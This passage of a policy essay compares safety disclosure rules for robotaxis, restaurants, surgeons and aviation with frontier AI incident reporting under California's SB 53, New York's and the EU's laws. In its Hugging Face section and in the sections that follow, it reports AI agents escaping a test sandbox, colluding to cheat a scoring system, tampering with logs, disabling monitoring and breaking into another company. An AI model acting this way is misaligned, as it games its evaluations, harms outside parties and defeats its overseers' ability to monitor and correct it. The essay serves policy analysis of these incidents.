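The shared simulator looks like the most practical of these, because a scene like the cyclist behind the bus is relevant to any car, whatever its sensors. A company that shared a scene would still reveal that it found the scene important, but not how it handled it. None of this has been tested on the companies in the study, though. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and all were from Western organizations. People who agree to talk about secret data are probably more open than their colleagues, so resistance to sharing inside these companies may be stronger than it appears from the interviews.

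### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Industries where the law made everybody publish can help show whether public pressure works. Bad performers can't stay silent under such a rule, which removes most of the selection problem.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants cards with their hygiene grades as it inspected them. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but the cards let diners see the result in the window.

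In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared restaurants and hospital admissions before and after the change. They had inspection results and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants. Cities within the county made posting compulsory at different times, so they could also compare compulsory with voluntary posting.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of compulsory posting | Later re-analysis |
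|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | Up 5.3% | Not re-examined |
| Revenue with an A | Up 5.7% | Not re-examined |
| Revenue with a B | Up 0.7% | Not re-examined |
| Revenue with a C | Down 1% | Not re-examined |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness | Down about 20% | Does not hold up |

The revenue figures are good evidence of outside pressure. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score changed. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B.

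The rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret, because inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. The hospital figures were supposed to show whether restaurants had actually become safer, since doctors have no reason to care about a restaurant's grade.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a serious problem with the evidence that restaurant grades cut hospital admissions by 20% in Los Angeles. They had assumed an effect of that size while designing a trial of grades in the Seattle area, then noticed that admissions varied too much for the trial to detect it. They re-examined Los Angeles using 26 years of hospital data instead of five, plus decades of illness reports.

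A few years before Los Angeles County began grading restaurants, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. Contaminated eggs were a major cause, and egg producers responded with stricter safety practices, so illness was already falling across the region. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

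Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the model still showed a fall of about 24%, compared with 27% for Los Angeles in the same data. When they corrected the model and compared Los Angeles with its neighbors, the estimated effect of compulsory posting was zero.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the fall is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but say it holds when compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This is possible, but the grades would have needed twice the effect in Orange County, which didn't have them, that they had in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none that were significant.

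The grades clearly gave restaurants a reason to get better scores, but nobody knows whether they reduced illness. The corrected result's margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. In a working-paper version of the research, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since the original study, without waiting to find out whether the grades work. The 20% figure came up in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

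Some later evidence suggests that warnings change behavior. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. The study again measured customers' intentions and inspection results, not illness.

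### Heart surgeons and sicker patients

Pressure can also lead people to improve their published numbers in harmful ways. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Each state adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that aren't in any database.

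A surgeon could therefore improve a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients. For example, a hospital might have 900 healthier patients, 2% of whom would die after surgery, and 100 sicker ones, 10% of whom would die with surgery and 20% without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, 28 people die, a death rate of 2.8%. If it turns away the sicker patients, its published rate falls to 2%, but 38 people die in total.

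In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect in nationwide records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured how sick patients were by their hospital spending in the year before treatment. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals have little control over who has one.

| Change in prior-year hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
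|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | Up 8.5% | Up 9.4% |
| Bypass patients | Down 7.0% | Up 0.1% |

Bypass patients became noticeably healthier in the two states with report cards, while heart attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere. In neighboring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, bypass patients' prior-year spending also fell, but only by 1.6%. After allowing for other differences, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the cards made the group of patients receiving bypasses 4% to 5% less sick, as measured by prior-year spending. Surgeons also operated on more heart attack patients, but the entire increase was among the healthier ones. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

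The cards also did some good. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But overall, treatment cost more and health got worse, especially among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Earlier studies that credited New York's cards with dramatic improvements looked mainly at patients who had surgery, so they would have missed the harm to anyone surgeons turned away.

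A robotaxi company under similar pressure could avoid difficult streets, bad weather or busy hours. That is less worrying than refusing surgery, since a cautious company arguably should avoid places its cars can't handle. But avoiding them would still make the company's driving look better than it was. Reporting mileage by city and neighborhood helps because it shows outsiders where the cars went.

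Publishing some measures would give companies a reason to make their cars less safe. California now collects data on hard braking, and the easiest way to reduce the hard-braking count is to program cars to brake less hard. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had limited its car's emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. A regulator that publishes hard-braking counts should therefore publish crash data alongside them.

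### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation uses a different method, which tries to gain the benefits of learning without the threat of public embarrassment. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

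The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA can't punish pilots. Staff remove names and other identifying details, then add the reports to a database that anyone can search.

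Reporting also gives pilots some legal protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license. This gives pilots a good reason to report near misses. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so a pilot can't escape responsibility for a crash by reporting it.

A newer program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, pools flight data and safety reports from competing airlines. Goedicke and colleagues note that Claybrook and Kildare proposed it as a model for self-driving cars.

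All this has plausibly prevented accidents, and could prevent one like the Dulles crash, but the effect is hard to measure. Airline flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved. Around the time the reporting system began, the FAA also made airlines install alarms that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The reporting system was open to the whole industry from the start, so there is no comparable group of airlines without it. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure either, because it rises when people become more willing to file them.

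A similar system could have helped in some of the self-driving cases. Uber's safety drivers routinely met jaywalkers in Tempe, and a driver could have told an outside body that the company was relying on a lone driver to deal with them. Before any regulator knew about the dragging at Cruise, more than 100 people attended a meeting where it came up. Each of them could have reported it through a confidential channel, although aviation's rules would not have protected the company, because somebody had already been hurt.

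Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft for many airlines, whereas only a few companies run robotaxis, often in different cities and in distinctive cars. A report about a vehicle with no steering wheel in Las Vegas would identify Zoox. The body running the reporting system could publish only the hazard, which is what other companies need, and leave out the city, the date and the type of car.

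## What frontier AI developers must disclose

The European Union has required frontier developers to disclose safety information since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. New York's requirements take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws require reports of serious incidents, but none gives the public anything like NHTSA's monthly crash file.

The California act is better known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", then signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains in more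 detail how to meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
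| What triggers an incident report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Much the same as California | Death, serious harm or disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
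| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, a report on each new model and yearly anonymized totals of incidents | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A summary of the training data, and summaries of safety documents where needed |
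| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's penalty is small for large frontier developers. One that barely meets the revenue test would lose 0.2% of a year's revenue for a violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but the civil penalties section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions only large developers.

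Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI (CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*).

### What goes into a California report

An SB 53 incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved a model in internal use. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" amend the report but doesn't have to. NHTSA's crash order required Cruise to update its report on the tenth day, and the company still left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. SB 53 does ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

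California's officials may see only the redacted versions of frontier developers' documents, whereas NHTSA had the full text of the crash narratives that Tesla redacted. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the original for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to send the original to the state.

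The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

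### Models below the compute threshold

SB 53 defines a *frontier model* by how much computing was used to train it, which assumes that the most capable models are trained with the most computing. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

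This probably doesn't exempt Anthropic from the law. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a single model above the threshold is enough, and nothing in the definition makes the status expire. Kaplan's statement was about "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the LessWrong post.

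But nearly all of the duties apply to frontier models, not to everything a frontier developer makes.

| Duty under SB 53 | Applies to a covered company's smaller models? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No |
| Publish a report with each new model | No |
| Summarize risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, only "encouraged" |
| Avoid misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk | No |
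| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower section refers to "foundation models", which have no compute threshold. The requirements in the other rows do have one, so Anthropic could release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing a report on it. If the company lost control of that model and somebody got hurt, SB 53 would not require an incident report. Anthropic might well publish a system card and report the incident voluntarily.

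The threshold is also hard to apply. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its work. Anthropic's totals also include this stage, according to backslashN. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total, 9 × 10²⁵, is below the threshold. If the developer later adds 2 × 10²⁵ to make an improved version, that version is above the threshold, even if the two models behave almost identically.

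SB 53 doesn't specify how to count computing when a large model generates the training data for a smaller one. Under a literal reading, the smaller model is a new model, not a modification of the larger one, so the computing that went into the larger one probably doesn't count toward the smaller one's total. The AI Act's introductory text is clearer on part of this, because it includes the computing used to generate synthetic data in the total.

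Outsiders can't easily check which models are covered. NHTSA names the companies bound by its crash order, but under SB 53 each developer works out for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and doesn't have to tell the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October outside estimates that only a few models were above 10²⁶, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major labs would probably reach that level soon. Kaplan says that public estimates of Anthropic's computing have typically been too high. The public therefore learned from a voluntary blog post, eleven months after the law took effect, that SB 53 might not cover most new Claude models.

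The Carnegie Endowment had warned that gains in efficiency could let riskier models fall below SB 53's threshold. It added that the law would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which government testers had found much easier to hijack than similar American ones. The legislature told California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But the department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold will take another bill.

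The EU's rule is less likely to miss these models, because its threshold is ten times lower. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

### System cards and broken promises

For each new frontier model, SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put this information in a system card, which most of the large ones were already publishing. Each large developer must also write, publish and comply with its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for the tests.

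The first prominent dispute over what developers must disclose concerned OpenAI's Astra models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until the company had better security (Fortune (2026)). But when OpenAI released Astra models in September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including one on "loss of control", according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini (2026)).

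If the Midas Project is right, SB 53 usefully turned a broken promise into a possible violation. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that never mentioned loss-of-control assessments would face less legal risk than one that promised them and didn't carry them out. A large developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, recently warned that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Competition could explain that retreat just as well as the law could.

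Some companies publish much more than SB 53 requires. After OpenAI published its *pretraining loss* curve, which tracks how well its models predict text before later training, Kaplan responded with a post that included Anthropic's own curve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company to verify its safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

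### A transparency score that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Of the 13 companies scored in 2025, IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney each received 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

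The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much companies changed, because the 2025 index added new questions and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Even so, the average is almost back to its 2023 level, which suggests that the improvement in 2024 was fragile. Wan and colleagues found that companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. SB 53 uses computing power to determine which developers it covers.

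Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is a poor guide to how well companies report danger. It covers many subjects, including environmental impact, so IBM can score 95 without building the most capable models. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than those that also sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for more paperwork. The 2025 scores were also final by October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has helped.

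### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had given them a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and searched for material that would help them pass.

The table is based mainly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The "message board" was a set of notes that the agents left for each other on an internal software server. OpenAI had not intended them to do this.

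| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | The responders |
| July 5 | Responders find that the server has been taken over, and shut it down | The responders, though their leaders don't realize the significance of the message board |
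| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder but not its origin |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not who did it |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Neither company knows OpenAI's agents did it |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both companies |
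| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | The public |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of discovering the link between its agents and Hugging Face, much faster than the 15 days SB 53 allows. Most of the delay came before that discovery, which OpenAI made eight weeks after the message board was first observed. Even then, the alert that led to the discovery was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems.

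At Cruise, more than 100 people heard about the dragging within hours, and the company failed to tell several regulators. At OpenAI, by contrast, different staff saw different warning signs and nobody put them together in time, by the company's own account. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped staff put those signs together sooner.

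OpenAI later described the message board at a security conference on August 5 and released a 37-page technical report on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The report includes the warnings from May and June, which were embarrassing to admit, but it still identifies one affected company only as "Organization 1".

### What the outside investigators added

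METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, jointly published a 91-page analysis on the same day. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Their main contribution was to explain what the agents were doing and why. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on the test between July 7 and 13. They found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and about 700 of the agents joined it. The incident therefore looks more like a widespread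 problem with how the models pursued a score than misbehavior by a few agents.

OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Readers of Tesla's blank crash narratives never had such assurance from anyone who had seen the full text.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could look at. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how serious the security failures were, or how effectively the company investigated and fixed them. "There's an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it," said Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group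 Encode AI.

OpenAI has therefore provided the only detailed account of what its staff knew and decided. Even in Cruise's case, where the company's own lawyers investigated, the public eventually got an account of who had learned about the dragging, when they learned of it, and what they said to each other. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

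At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognizes four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Two require death or injury and another requires actual catastrophic harm, but nobody has reported any such harm from the break-in.

The remaining kind is harder to rule out. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had got around OpenAI's controls and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI was testing whether they could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Whether this materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and Mission Local doesn't report which part of the definition the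 state thought was missing. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told the site only that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company.

It is also unclear whether the models involved count as frontier models, the only ones for which SB 53 requires incident reports. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says this model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but doesn't say how much computing either one took to train.

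The law also didn't cover similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed the hijacking in September. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face break-in, but only after Hugging Face had announced it, so that doesn't show that OpenAI would disclose an incident nobody else had noticed. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

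### California's lawsuit and the Commission's questions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after an investigation that began with the Hugging Face attack. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. The suit alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a "public nuisance". Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

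OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta used some of OpenAI's other disclosures against it. He cited the company's early October report that agents working inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

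If voluntary reports end up as evidence in lawsuits, cautious companies may publish fewer of them. But a company that knows its agents can disable monitoring and still tells customers the agents are safe shouldn't be protected just because it published the problem somewhere else. The court has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI did anything like that.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

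Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Their argument is stronger for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, although the agents in the test ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions. If the EU rules apply, OpenAI had less time to report than in California. The code of practice gives signatories five days after they learn that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days began on July 20, the report would have been due on July 25.

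### Incident reports remain unpublished

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published an incident report filed under any of these laws. SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. State officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized annual totals starting in January 2027. New York will have no reports to release until its law takes effect, and companies report to the EU's AI Office in confidence.

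It isn't clear whether anyone has filed a report in California. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI's October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring sounds closer to the law's definition of a critical safety incident than many other disclosures, but if the company filed a report on it, the public would not know.

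The best public count of incidents currently comes from outside government. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results. Most of these would probably not meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. If California's first annual total is zero, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definition was too narrow, or companies failed to report.

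## Which lessons from self-driving cars apply to frontier AI

An outsider judging how safe a robotaxi fleet is needs the number of crashes, the miles driven, descriptions of the crashes, and a threshold that separates serious crashes from minor ones. Each has a rough equivalent in frontier AI, but some equivalents work much better than others.

| Self-driving cars | Frontier AI | Is there a workable equivalent? |
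|---|---|---|
| Crash | Safety incident | Partly; people disagree about what counts as one incident |
| Miles driven | Users, tasks or agent hours | Yes for everyday harms, but the choice of unit can reverse the trend |
| Crash narrative | Incident description | Yes, and it could be better than the car version |
| Police-reportable crash | Severity threshold | Not yet |

### What counts as one incident

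A crash is a physical impact, so people reading the same report will usually agree on whether one happened. What counts as an AI incident is less clear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident covers only actual harm. They also ask whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many.

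The number of incidents can depend heavily on what counts as one. The Hugging Face break-in could be one incident or about 700, one for each agent that joined the attack. A sensible rule would be to count each connected episode once and record how many agents took part. That rule doesn't help when a chatbot gives the same bad medical advice to 10,000 people. Only the model connects those conversations, so counting each one seems more informative.

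### Describing an incident

The narrative is the best match of the four. An AI agent can leave a detailed log of its work, so its developer often has more evidence than a robotaxi company trying to work out what a cyclist did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator is likely to need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

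Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, disagree about the form. The Commission's template asks open questions, such as "What is the likely cause?", while the OECD prefers detailed categories. Experience with self-driving cars suggests asking for both, because coded fields and narratives each left out facts that the other contained.

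### How bad is bad enough

Researchers could sort robotaxi crashes by whether people would normally report them to the police. AI incidents have no comparable reporting custom. Current laws mostly set the reporting threshold at death, injury or catastrophe, which excludes most of what developers have disclosed so far.

A similar test for AI misconduct might be whether the company would have called its lawyers, its customers or the police if a human contractor had done the same thing. This test would clearly cover breaking into another company's servers but not deleting the wrong temporary file. But some misconduct has no human equivalent, such as a thousand copies of one model colluding, so a law would have to list those cases separately.

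Loopholes matter whichever incidents lawmakers require companies to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of nine safety-critical American industries from aviation to pesticides, cites research on state laws that let companies keep quiet about stolen data if it was encrypted. Companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

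### One record, several incident rates

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots responded badly to Americans seeking support about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that show possible suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models gave undesired responses. The paper assumes that both figures hold for other companies' chatbots.

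By this estimate, 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations went badly in 2024, and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough, and the source's model gives only a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. Dividing by users instead would show the same improvement, but only because the calculation applies the same 0.15% share of users to every month. Outsiders cannot tell whether that share changed.

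The choice of unit matters even more for agents, because the length of their tasks is changing. Suppose a developer's customers start giving its agents longer jobs:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 60 | |
| Users | 1 million | 1 million | |
| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million | |
| Agent hours | 2 million | 20 million | |
| Incidents per million users | 20 | 60 | Up 200% |
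| Incidents per million tasks | 2 | 3 | Up 50% |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 10 | 3 | Down 70% |

The developer could honestly advertise the last row and a critic could quote the first, but someone deciding whether to hand over a task would care most about the middle one. Agent hours look the most like miles, but they are a less consistent unit because a faster model does more in an hour. If a new chip doubled an agent's speed, its incidents per hour would double even though its behavior hadn't changed.

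No single unit of measurement is enough, so a developer would need to report several, including the hours its agents spend on internal work that has no users. Even several units would not be enough for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

### Proposals that borrow from transport

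*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before SB 53 became law, called a reporting system for harmful events a "critical first step" toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. The report drew partly on examples from transport, as did *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), in which Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 existing reporting systems, including one of NHTSA's. They recommended a legal duty to report only the most severe events, with voluntary reports for the rest. They warned that a broad duty could overwhelm the agency with reports of little value.

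Wei and Heim add that the same system can rarely be used both to help an industry learn and to punish it, because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to someone who may fine them. This conflict affects most of the duties below.

### Report exposure

The evidence from self-driving cars supports this duty most strongly. Outsiders could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because it published its mileage, but they could only estimate a wide range for Cruise, whose mileage was missing.

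Many developers charge by usage and already measure it, so collecting the figures should take little extra work. The main drawback is commercial. Rivals could learn from usage totals how well a product is selling, and hours of internal agent work would give them some idea of how much of its own research a developer has automated. Developers would therefore be the main objectors, and Wei and Heim note that they have already been reluctant to share data about their models. Publishing rounded quarterly totals would address much of this objection, and outsiders can do a lot with even a single published rate, as OpenAI's 0.15% shows.

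### Forbid blank descriptions

A ban on complete redaction would have made Tesla's earliest robotaxi narratives public some ten months sooner, at almost no cost to the company.

Reporting an incident would take more work for an AI developer than for a self-driving car company. NHTSA allows two hours for a crash report, but days of agent logs take much longer to summarize, and someone must check the summary for customer data and methods an attacker could copy. Developers would object that descriptions reveal trade secrets, but their security staff would have a stronger objection, that descriptions could help attackers.

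The duty could still cover what happened, whom it affected, which safeguard failed and whether the developer has fixed it, while leaving out exact commands and prompts. For example, "An agent found a password in a shared folder and used it to enter another company's server" is informative but doesn't give enough detail to repeat the intrusion.

### Correct incomplete reports promptly

Cruise told NHTSA in its ten-day update that nothing had changed, which shows that a fixed date for updating an incident report is not enough. A deadline should also start when the company learns a fact that would change a reader's understanding of the incident.

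Wei and Heim suggest requiring companies to report severe AI incidents in phases, with a quick first notice and the details later. This would take up staff time when the company can least spare it and create legal risk, since every correction shows that the first account was incomplete. Company lawyers would object with some reason, since Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Lawmakers could respond by counting a prompt correction in the company's favor and requiring companies to keep their logs. SB 53 permits corrections but doesn't require them, so even a modest requirement would be an improvement.

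### Give regulators more than the public

NHTSA could read the narratives that Tesla redacted, but California's officials may not get the same access to frontier developers' safety documents.

Much of the cost of reducing secrecy about AI safety would fall on the state, because an office that holds descriptions of working attacks needs excellent security and staff who can understand them. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

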